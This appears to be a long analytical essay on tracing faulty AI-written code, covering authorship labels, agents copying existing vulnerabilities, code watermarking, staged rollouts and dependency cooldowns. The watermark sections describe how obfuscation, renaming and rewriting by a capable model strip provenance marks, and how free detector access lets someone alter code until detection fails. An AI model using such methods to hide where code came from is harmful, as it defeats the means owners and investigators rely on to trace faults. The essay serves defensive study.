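A fair comparison should include labelled code that caused no trouble. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 37,623 labelled pull requests from five agents, along with matched human contributions, through 90 days of maintenance. As a group, the agents produced fewer security smells (patterns that suggest a weakness) than the humans. Developers reverted Codex's changes at half the rate of human changes, and Devin's at 1.3 times the human rate. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses labelled commits in more than 6,000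 repositories to track whether problems introduced by AI tools persist or get fixed. Both studies were possible only because the code was labelled, so they may not represent people who remove the labels.

Individual developers have their own reasons to leave a label out. RedMonk notes that AI has greatly reduced the effort of submitting code, but not the risk to the project that accepts it. It expects some contributors not to disclose that they didn't write the code they submit. Leaving out the label immediately benefits a contributor who fears that a maintainer will reject AI-written code or examine it more closely, while a label is useful only later, if someone issues a warning about the model that wrote the code.

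Even projects that require labels disagree about how much detail to ask for. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the tool name and model version in the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" trailer with just "LLM". Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed off on the change in Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026). Reviewers can still see from the shorter form that AI took part, but it is nearly useless for a recall because it would match the output of every model. Another proposal was to drop the requirement, but a developer objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that reviewers and maintainers need to know how contributors used AI tools.

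### When an agent copies an existing flaw

An accurate label can still mislead an investigator, because agents take many of their flaws from code already in the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

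In one experiment with 20 tasks, agents filled in a missing piece of real C or C++ code where a mistake could cause a memory error. The researchers then built the program and ran an input known to trigger the original vulnerability. Across five models, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

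The effect was smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to existing ones that it didn't depend on. Compared with having no existing applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. These tests included faulty authorisation, the general type of weakness in the upload example. The agents mainly copied flaws relevant to the task, and unrelated flaws nearby made little difference.

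Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between results in secure and insecure surrounding code, while warning them not to copy bugs partly closed it. When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. These explanations fit the experimental result, though a model's account of its own choices may be unreliable.

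An earlier review of security problems in AI coding tools, *SoK* (2025), seems to contradict this. It found that showing six models insecure examples increased vulnerabilities by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. That experiment used short functions placed in the prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues tested newer agents that explore a project by themselves. Their largest effects came from tasks that required the agent to understand the surrounding code. Their design is closer to how developers now use agents, so it is probably the better guide for recall, although it included only 20 C and C++ tasks.

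Suppose a human developer at TaxDesk wrote a download function without an ownership check in 2021, and an agent copied the pattern into three new functions in 2026. The labels would correctly name the model, but checking that model's output at other companies might reveal nothing. Searching inside TaxDesk for similar functions, whoever wrote them, would work better. Other models may have copied the same code, so a search for one model's label could miss some of the copies.

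Labels could still make the clean-up easier. Sun and colleagues asked the same three agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. An owner could therefore ask an agent to review every labelled commit again after a warning. The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms this would cause, because the agents were asked to review only vulnerable code.

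### What a label needs for a recall

To be useful in a recall, a label should give at least the model version, the date, the tool, and the file and line numbers. The version matters because a new one may write code differently. The date matters because a company can change a model or its instructions without changing the name. The tool matters because the same model may behave differently with other instructions or access to other files. File and line numbers let the owner check the 80 lines the model wrote without reviewing the whole 2,000-line commit.

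| Record | Tool | Model version | Date | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Authored-By trailer | Usually | Sometimes | Date of commit | Whole commit |
| Kernel trailer with model version | Yes | Yes | Date of commit | Whole commit |
| Kernel trailer with "LLM" only | No | No | Date of commit | Whole commit |
| Agent Trace record | Optional | Optional | Yes | Files and line ranges |
| SLSA build attestation | Build service only | No | Date of build | Whole package |

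Agent Trace, in the fourth row, is an open specification from the company behind the Cursor code editor. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) explains that git blame can show that someone changed a line but not whether it was a human or an AI. An Agent Trace record labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Cognition (2026), which makes Devin, supports the format because it can connect each change to the conversation that produced it. This link would be particularly useful for investigating copied flaws if the conversation shows which files the agent had read. It would only work while somebody keeps the conversation and lets the investigator see it.

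The *Agent Trace* format has the same weakness as the SBOM formats, because it requires very little information. Its schema requires only a format version, an identifier, a timestamp and a list of files, so a record can be valid without naming the tool.

Better formats also do nothing for code that has no label. If Zhao's estimate is right, only 10% to 20% of vulnerabilities from AI-written code in open source have a recognisable signature. At that rate, an investigator could use labels to find 5,000 to 10,000 of the 50,000 applications with the upload fault. To find the other 40,000 or more, the investigator would need evidence in the code itself, such as a hidden mark that remains after someone deletes the trailer. The share of code with labels could be lower or higher in private code, where outside researchers can't count them.

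## Can a watermark identify AI-written code?

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a text or program that someone with a secret key can detect. The pattern is in the code itself, so it stays with the 80 lines of upload code when a developer pastes them into a project, even if someone later deletes the commit trailer. A watermark might therefore help find some of the 40,000 or more applications whose code has no recognisable label. But code leaves little room for a hidden pattern, and everyday edits can erase it.

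### Marking text as the model writes it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could just as well be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the process is slightly different:

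1. The model gives every possible next token a probability, as usual.
2. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to get a number. The number looks random, but the same key and tokens always produce the same one.
3. That number, instead of an ordinary random one, settles the choice between plausible tokens.
4. Later, a detector with the key repeats the calculation along a text and tests whether the choices fit the key more often than they would by chance.

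The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the "green list" scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). For each token it generates, the software puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a green list and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. The preceding tokens determine the list, so a token can be green in one place and not in another. The detector counts the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens.

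In a text without the watermark, each token has a probability γ of being green. The expected count is then γT, and if the tokens are independent, the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Take 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green. An unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would reach 130 only about once in 75,000 tries. (Treating the count as a bell curve gives one in 90,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that this shortcut understates false alarms.)

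Now suppose the 200 tokens are code, and only 40 of them are free choices. The other 160, such as closing brackets and the names of existing variables, are forced, and on average half of them will be green by chance. If 65% of the free tokens are green, the detector should find 26 + 80 = 106 green tokens, so the expected z is only about 0.85. Roughly one unmarked text in five would score at least that high.

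Detection improves slowly as the text gets longer. If every token were a free choice and 65% were green, about 180 tokens would give an expected z of 4. With only one free token in five, it would take about 4,400. The upload code might have 800 tokens, which at that rate would give an expected z of about 1.7.

### Marking code without breaking it

One remedy is to mark and count only the free tokens. In the example above, this would raise the expected z from 0.85 to 1.9. An earlier scheme called SWEET does this by marking only high-entropy tokens, where the model is unsure what to write next. But Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, found that keywords and other tokens critical to the syntax often have the highest entropy, so marking high-entropy tokens can corrupt the program's logic. Their scheme, STONE, does not mark those syntax-critical tokens. *Preserving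 Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) uses the programming language's grammar to decide both where to place the mark and how strongly to apply it.

A badly placed watermark can make a model's code less likely to work. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several schemes on the same small model. Without a watermark, the model solved 55% of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt. It solved 31% with a green-list watermark and 42% with SWEET. The researchers instead trained the model to leave a pattern that a detector can learn to recognise, while also rewarding it for code that passes its tests. That version solved 58%.

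STONE keeps the code correct, but its mark is hard to detect in short programs. Choi, Gao and Duan re-tested STONE in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) after correcting three errors in its published software. With the detector set to falsely flag 1% of unmarked programs, it detected only 42.8% of the marked ones.

Scoring several pieces of code together can make a watermark easier to detect. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, 2024) tested an older green-list scheme on functions of about 100 tokens and detected the watermark in fewer than 30% of them. When they scored three functions together, the detection rate rose above 70%. The owner of TaxDesk could score all the code from one period together. A positive result would suggest that the model had worked on the project, but wouldn't show which functions it wrote.

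### What Claude's watermark can and can't show

Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text in August 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). SynthID-Text changes only how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, and the detector doesn't need to run the model.

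SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The software draws a group of candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Each round has its own key, which is combined with the preceding tokens to assign every candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The winning token therefore tends to have more 1s than usual. A detector averages these values over the whole text. Without a watermark, the average should be about one half.

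All the candidates come from the model's own distribution, so the method should not favour words the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests. It also says that code generally has less watermarking than other text, because a different token would often break the program. Arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, can still carry the watermark.

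According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers 19 models, including when people use them through Claude Code or cloud providers. It may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and some other groups can apply for access. So can selected companies that the Act requires to check their own Claude output. An ordinary software company such as TaxDesk's owner would probably not qualify.

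Even with access, the owner would learn less than from an accurate label. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or chat. A positive result means Claude probably took part in writing the text, but it doesn't distinguish code that Claude wrote from human code that Claude heavily edited. It also doesn't give the model version, which the owner needs if only one version tends to leave out ownership checks.

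A genuine mark shows that Claude processed the code after watermarking began in August 2026, but not in which month. Code from before then, including all the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus counted, has no mark.

Outsiders have no good substitute for the official detector. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by checking whether certain preceding tokens shifted the model's choice between four words. A published test found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in the same model, but the planned analysis was inconclusive because the model refused many requests, and did so unevenly.

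The follow-up is more informative about model versions. Sonnet 5 showed no clear shift in September 2026. In November, after Anthropic had listed it as watermarked, Sonnet 5 and two newer models showed shifts that closely matched Fable's. Desyatirikov notes that shared keys would produce such a match, although Haiku 4.5, which is also watermarked, showed no shift. If the versions share keys, even Anthropic could not use the watermark to tell them apart.

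A company could instead give each version its own key and have the detector try them all, but every extra key adds another chance of a false alarm. With 19 independent keys and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about 17% of unmarked files would match at least one. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms, but it would need longer pieces of code.

### Adding an identifier afterwards

A watermark can also carry a message, whose length in bits is called the payload. The schemes described so far have no payload, since the detector only estimates whether the mark is there. A 4-bit payload can distinguish 16 identifiers, fewer than the number of Claude models on Anthropic's list. A 24-bit payload can distinguish about 16.8 million, enough for every version of every model and many different settings.

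Choi and colleagues fit 24 bits into a Python file after the model has written it, using choices that don't affect what the program does. A variable's name can have one of four styles, such as num_val or NumVal, which gives two bits. The method also uses eight pairs of equivalent code patterns, such as a < b and b > a, and each place where either pattern in a pair occurs gives one bit.

The method works as follows:

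1. The software turns a four-character identifier such as "gpt4" into 24 bits and adds check bits for correcting errors.
2. It lists all the suitable variables and patterns in the file. A secret key assigns each of them to part of the message.
3. It rewrites the names and patterns to match. In a typical file of about 90 lines, there are 64 places to store 32 bits, so each bit has two "votes".
4. To read the identifier, a detector with the key counts the votes for each bit. It treats ties as missing and uses the check bits to fill them in.

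The researchers tested this on 1,750 files: 1,250 human-written solutions to programming problems and 500 from GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They recovered the identifier from every unaltered file. They then made 17 types of change, including renaming variables and undoing one kind of pattern throughout a file. The table shows some of the results with the same level of error correction.

| Change after marking | Human code, about 40 lines | Human code, about 460 lines | GPT-4.1 code, about 110 lines | Llama 4 code, about 60 lines |
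|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 variables renamed | 98.4% | 100% | 92.8% | 99.6% |
| 8 variables renamed | 1.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 24.4% |
| Most common pattern undone | 41.6% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 71.2% |

The watermark is more reliable in longer files because each bit has more votes. Stronger error correction can also help. With more check bits, the watermark survived eight renamed variables in 97.6% of human-written files of about 90 lines. But the extra check bits left fewer votes for each bit, which made the watermark easier to destroy by undoing a common pattern.

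A large payload also reduces false alarms. If an unmarked file produced a random message, it would match a given 4-bit identifier once in 16 times, but a given 24-bit identifier only once in 16.8 million. Choi and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,750 unmarked files, which is consistent with the theory, but a sample of this size can only rule out rates above about 0.2%.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, also mark code through variable names and equivalent code patterns, with error correction. Their scheme can record different facts, such as the organisation and the model, in separate layers, so the facts don't have to share one message. They detected the mark with 99.2% accuracy on average, and at most 0.14% of programs stopped working correctly. A layer for the model version would be useful in a recall.

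These schemes work best on whole files, but the upload code is often only a small part of one. The detector in the 24-bit scheme numbers the variables and patterns in order, so adding other code changes the numbering. An investigator would probably have to cut out the same 80 lines before reading the mark. Many teams also have naming rules, and a developer who changes NumVal back to num_val to follow them would unintentionally damage the mark.

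### How much survives rewriting?

In a 2024 study by Suresh and colleagues, five small edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged cut detection of one green-list watermark from 79% to between 22% and 58%. The study used early models, but later work on newer schemes found worse results.

*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested SynthID-Text, SWEET and a green-list scheme on code that had gone through obfuscators, which make a program hard to read without changing what it does. Some were minifiers, which websites routinely use to make their code smaller. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random marked program a higher score than a random unmarked one. Before obfuscation, each scheme reached more than 0.9 with some settings. Afterwards, all but nine of 1,280 results were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

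They also give a theoretical reason. These watermarks depend on short runs of tokens, and equivalent programs can have different runs. If the mark is unrelated to what the program does, then after enough random changes the detector will flag marked code no more often than unmarked code. That assumption held for 96% of the 1,620 programs they checked. The study did not test Claude's version of SynthID-Text, but I see no reason to expect it to do much better, because it too depends on the preceding tokens.

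In a recall, an investigator's chance of finding the watermark depends on which copy of the code they have. TaxDesk's website sends visitors minified code, and minification has probably removed the watermark. TaxDesk's owner still has the source code from before minification, where the watermark may be intact.

Identifiers added after code is generated are less likely to survive when another language model rewrites the code. When Choi and colleagues asked four capable models to refactor marked files, the identifier survived in at most 1.6% of them. It survived in 32.8% of files refactored by the weaker GPT-3.5, mainly because that model left many names and patterns unchanged. The researchers also prove that no such mark can survive if the new code depends only on what the old program does.

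A model that rewrites code also reads the original and may keep some of its patterns. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this by training a watermark against a language model that kept looking for better ways to remove it. After five models, including GPT-5.5, rewrote the code, detection had an AUROC of 0.742 and 75.3% of the message bits were read correctly. More than 99.7% of the marked programs still passed their tests. This is an improvement on marks that vanish completely, but the message has only four bits. If bit errors are independent, all four would be right about 32% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

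The watermark that Javidnia and colleagues trained into a model also survived rewriting better than older ones. Its AUROC fell by 2% to 9%, compared with 11% to 17% for SWEET and the green-list scheme. On one of the two sets of problems, however, SWEET started with a higher AUROC and remained slightly ahead after rewriting. Small models did the rewriting, so a current model would probably remove more of the watermark.

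### Searching a million files

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large search. Suppose an investigator scans a million files, and the model wrote 50,000 (5%) of them. A detector that detects 80% of the model's files will find 40,000 and miss 10,000. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will wrongly flag 9,500 of the other 950,000 files. About 81% of the 49,500 flagged files will therefore be the model's.

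An 80% detection rate is optimistic for short pieces of code. The table also shows the result with the 42.8% rate that Choi and colleagues measured for STONE, and with a model that wrote a smaller share of the files.

| Share of files the model wrote | Detection rate | True hits | False hits | Hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 21,400 | 9,500 | 69% |
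| 0.5% | 80% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |

The last row matters most for a recall of code from one model version, because a single version may have written only a small share of the code. The detector is as accurate there as in the first row, but most of its hits are false positives.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the marked code. The 800-token upload code has an expected z of 1.7, so a threshold that allows 1% false alarms would catch about a quarter of the copies. A threshold of z = 4 would cause about 30 false alarms in a million unmarked files, but would catch only about 1% of the copies.

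The investigator can reduce the work by first selecting files that handle uploads. If there are 20,000 of these and the first row's rates apply, the detector would flag 990 files instead of 49,500. But it might then be better to test all 20,000 for a missing ownership check, because other models may make the same mistake and the detector would miss 200 of the 1,000 files that this model wrote. The watermark would still be useful for deciding which files to test first.

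### Cooperation and proof

A false hit in a search of this kind leads to one unnecessary review, which is tolerable if the owner wants to find the fault. It is much more serious if someone uses the hit to blame a developer or an AI company. Even a genuine mark could mislead, because a person can write harmful code and ask Claude to rework it. Anthropic says that a detected mark is not fully conclusive and that the absence of one doesn't show that a person wrote the text, so an owner can't assume that unmarked files are safe.

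A watermark offers little protection against someone who wants to hide where code came from, since one rewrite by a capable model may be enough to remove it. Wider access to the detector would make removal even easier because, as Choi and colleagues point out, anyone who can query a detector freely can keep altering a file until the result changes. They suggest limiting queries and letting only the provider run the detector. But a recall works best if all 50,000 owners can check their own code, including private code they may not want to send to an AI company.

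A watermark suits owners who have kept their source code and are willing to search it. Many of them could have used labels instead, if the labels had survived. The watermark is most useful where a label was lost by accident, for example in a squash merge that erased the agent's name, because nobody was trying to remove the watermark.

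## What does releasing in stages catch?

Component lists, labels and watermarks help people find copies of a faulty artifact once someone knows about the fault. A staged rollout limits how many copies exist by then. The maker first releases the artifact to a small share of users and widens the release only if no fault appears. This works well for faults that appear quickly and visibly, such as crashes, but badly for rare or silent ones.

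### Shares, waiting times and a rule for stopping

A company with an app on 5 million devices might release a new version like this:

1. It installs the version on its own staff's devices, and then on 1% of customers' devices (50,000).
2. It waits for a set time, say three days, while those devices report back. Engineers call this bake-in time.
3. It compares a chosen measure, such as crashes per device, with the same measure on devices that still run the old version.
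4. If the new version is worse by more than a limit fixed in advance, the company stops and restores the old one. Otherwise it moves on to 10% of devices, and later to all of them.

Microsoft updates its Defender security software in a similar way. It also suggests that organisations stage the updates among their own machines, starting with those of lower value. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a fault that affects only a hospital's main servers won't appear on its spare laptops. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston says the early groups protect against false assumptions about hardware and location, which is a reason to include a variety of machines in them.

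The makeup of the first group would matter for the upload library too. If the first 500 of its 50,000 applications are all internal tools where staff are allowed to see every file, no leak can occur in the first stage, however long the maker waits.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world without releasing it in stages. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that, by Microsoft's count, about 8.5 million machines crashed. This was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

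CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how a file passed the company's release check and then crashed Windows. The file specified what suspicious behaviour the sensor, the company's program on each computer, should look for. It could use 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. The software that checked new files was also written for 21, so it passed the file. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and caused the crash.

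According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later. It already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff and early adopters. But it classed these files as configuration data, not code, and did not stage them.

Staging would have worked very well against this fault, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file and stopped reporting. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour or two, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires the security companies in its partner programme to do the same.

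However, staging had not caught the underlying fault, which dated from a sensor version released in February. No file used the 21st value for nearly five months, so even a very large group of early users would have seen no crash.

### How many copies does it take to see a fault?

Suppose each copy has a probability p of showing a fault during the waiting time, and the copies fail independently. The chance that none of n copies shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the maker needs enough copies to bring this down to 5%:

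n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, the maker needs about 3/p copies. If p is one in 10,000, that is 29,956 copies, so a first stage of 50,000 devices should be enough.

But an occurrence helps only if someone notices it. If monitoring detects only one occurrence in ten, the maker needs about 300,000 copies. The table applies this to the app with 5 million devices.

| Devices reached so far | Expected occurrences | Chance that the fault occurs | Chance that someone notices it |
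|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (0.1%) | 0.5 | 39% | 5% |
| 50,000 (1%) | 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 500,000 (10%) | 50 | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 5,000,000 (100%) | 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A 1% first stage would reveal the fault 99% of the time with perfect monitoring, but only 39% of the time if monitoring missed nine in ten occurrences.

A first stage without problems also doesn't rule out many occurrences in the full release. If 50,000 devices show nothing and the monitoring is perfect, the maker can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/50,000. At that rate, the full release would have 300 occurrences. This number depends only on the share of users in the first stage, so it would also be 300 for a library that goes first to 500 of 50,000 applications. If monitoring detects only one occurrence in ten, the number rises to 3,000.

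Waiting longer between stages also makes a fault more likely to show up before the next one. If a fault has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on a device over a week, the chance that it appears on at least one of 50,000 devices is 99% if the maker waits a week, but 51% if the maker waits only a day.

The formula also assumes that people can tell the fault from ordinary failures. The number of sensors connected to CrowdStrike typically varies by about 1% from week to week, so that count would not reveal a fault that disconnected one sensor in 10,000. Suppose one device in 1,000 crashes during the waiting time for unrelated reasons, and the new fault adds one crash per 10,000 devices. Among 50,000 devices, the maker would expect 50 ordinary crashes, give or take about seven, and five extra ones. The maker would need 900,000 devices for the extra crashes to reach three times the usual variation.

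### Harm before the first warning

Let s be the probability that someone notices a given occurrence and recognises it as a fault. Let E be the expected number of occurrences up to and including the first one noticed. The first occurrence adds one to the count, and with probability 1 − s nobody notices it and the wait starts again. So E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives E = 1/s. If s is one in ten, the fault will occur ten times on average by the time the maker gets its first warning.

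Smaller stages reduce the harm that happens before the maker can react, though they do not reduce this number. If all 5 million devices install the app at once, all 500 occurrences may happen before anyone reads the first report. With stages, the maker would very probably have a warning by the time the app reached 10% of devices, after about 50 occurrences at most.

For the upload library, s could be very small. Suppose that in a tenth of the first 500 applications, a user opens a stranger's file during the waiting time. If each of these 50 leaks has a 1 in 200 chance of leading someone to the fault, the first stage has only a 22% chance of revealing it. Revealing the fault would take 200 leaks on average.

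Staging helps with repeated harms that are tolerable in small numbers, such as crashes, but not with a harm that is unacceptable even once. If a fault in an insulin pump's software can kill a patient, the maker may learn about it from a death in the first group. A smaller group makes a death less likely at that stage, but it also makes the maker less likely to discover the fault before widening the release. The maker could watch for an earlier, milder sign, such as a dose blocked by the pump's safety limit, but some faults give none.

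### Cooldowns

Users can stage releases themselves with a cooldown, a rule not to install a release until it has been public for a set time. This mainly protects against attackers who take over a popular package. A new version on a registry such as PyPI or npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) is available worldwide within seconds, and many projects install it automatically. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in its data used at least one package within a day of the package's release.

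In 2026, attackers modified LiteLLM, a widely used Python package, to steal passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the malicious versions. PyPI's example of how to avoid such releases is a three-day cooldown, which means waiting until a version is three days old before installing it.

Cooldowns have quickly become common. According to Andrew Nesbitt's survey of package managers, five JavaScript tools added them in the six months from September 2025. Waiting times vary widely. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, and the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade.

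*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had turned on Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026, when it was still optional. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days.

In a staged rollout, the maker chooses who gets a release first and monitors that group. If users instead set a cooldown, which delays their installation of new releases, the first group consists of people who haven't set one, and there may be nobody monitoring them.

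### Twelve attacks with stolen credentials

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well cooldowns work. It reconstructs 12 incidents, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of existing packages. The incidents run from 2018 to the compromise of axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026. Santos-Grueiro used advisories and post-mortems to work out how long each of the 41 malicious releases stayed online.

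The median time online was 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. The other 40 were online for at most 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have kept out as many as a seven-day one.

These figures apply to a strict cooldown, which never installs a release younger than the limit. The JavaScript package manager pnpm now has a one-day cooldown by default, but it installs a younger release if no older one meets the project's requirements.

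Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm rule that rejects releases with weaker provenance than earlier ones. This rule can catch a package that an attacker uploads by hand.

The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. All 17 came from the five incidents in which the package already had such evidence, because the rule had nothing to compare in the others. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding the missing evidence. For 13, an attestation from a repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, because the rule checks only whether an attestation exists, not which repository it names. For the other two, the attacker had the maintainer's account and could have registered a different build service.

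| Measure | Releases kept out, of 41 | Kept out if attackers had added evidence where they could |
|---|---|---|
| One-day wait | 36 | 36 |
| Seven-day wait | 40 | 40 |
| Provenance rule | 17 | 2 |
| One-day wait and provenance rule | 41 | 36 |

The rule flags all five releases that would have outlasted a one-day wait, but attackers could have added evidence to each of them. In some cases Santos-Grueiro also had to infer that the evidence was missing, because the release is no longer in the registry.

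The rule also blocks legitimate security fixes. With it on, pnpm could not install the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Version 6.3.1 of semver, a package that many others depend on, caused 14 of these failures. A maintainer had copied a security fix from a newer version to an older one and published it by hand. The newer version had provenance and the manual release didn't, so pnpm rejected the fix as a possible takeover. Among 997 recently updated packages, 7.6% failed to install.

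Of 4,516 public repositories that use the rule, 994 now make an exception for that version of semver. A more general remedy would compare a release only with others in the same major version. This would let the semver fix through, but also one of the two malicious axios releases, which the attacker published on an older version line that had no provenance.

### How far to trust the cooldown figures

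The 41 releases came from 12 incidents, and they are weaker evidence than 41 independent cases because releases from the same incident tend to go undiscovered for a similar time. A one-day wait would have kept out every malicious release in 10 of the 12 incidents, and a seven-day wait would have done so in 11. Even if the 12 incidents were a random sample, 10 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate for the one-day wait of anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

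The figures are lower for a broader set of attacks. Santos-Grueiro also collected npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, which cover 4,229 malicious versions of established packages. An advisory appeared within one day for 76% of them, within seven days for 83% and within 30 days for 90%. Registries often remove a release before anyone publishes an advisory, so the share that a cooldown would have kept out is probably higher.

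Both sets contain only attacks that somebody discovered. If attackers had made another ten malicious releases that nobody has found yet, a seven-day wait would have kept out 40 of 51, or 78%, instead of 98%. Nobody knows how many undiscovered attacks there are, but attacks that take a long time to find are more likely to be missing from the data.

William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in a widely read blog post in November 2025, looked at ten attacks. Nesbitt reports that eight of them were discovered in less than a week. A backdoor in the compression tool xz took the longest, at about five weeks. According to the blogger insanitybit, it was found because a system was running slower than expected.

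### What if everyone waits?

insanitybit objects that all these figures come from a world in which many people update quickly. If everybody waited a week, attackers could adapt, and it might simply take longer to discover their code. Nobody has data from a world like that.

In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) summarises Woodruff's reply. Security companies scan new releases and have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, so finding it doesn't depend on someone being harmed first. Some people will also always want the newest version.

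This is a good answer for malware with recognisable features, such as code that collects passwords during installation and sends them to an unknown server, but a much weaker one for accidental faults. Datadog points out that unintentional vulnerabilities would outlast any cooldown. A malware scanner would find nothing suspicious in the upload library, so someone would probably have to discover the leak by using the library. If all 50,000 applications waited a week to install it, both the leaks and the search for their cause would start a week later.

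People also disagree about whether waiting is fair. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a while so that scanners, maintainers and volunteers can examine it. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to introduce now that people expect new releases instantly. Debian, a Linux distribution, already has something similar. Nesbitt notes that a new version spends 2 to 10 days in Debian's "unstable" branch before moving to "testing".

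Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes a way to share the risk. Each project would use its own identifier and the release details to compute an effectively random number h between 0 and 1, then wait 14 × √h days before adopting the release. Half of all projects would wait more than 9.9 days, although the post describes the scheme as favouring early adoption. A malicious release that stayed online for three hours would be available to only about one project in 12,500.

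This would make cooldowns more like a real staged rollout, with a first group that resembles the rest. But someone would still have to notice what goes wrong in the early projects, and the upload fault is hard to notice.

### Waiting for a security fix

A cooldown also delays releases that fix faults, so many tools exempt security updates. Dependabot does this by default, and PyPI advises people who use cooldowns to also scan for known vulnerabilities so that urgent fixes aren't delayed.

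The exception works only if the tool can identify a release as a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) explains that Dependabot proposes a security update only after someone has published an advisory, but can propose an ordinary update as soon as a new version is out. If the maintainer releases the fix before the advisory, a cooldown delays the fix like any other new version.

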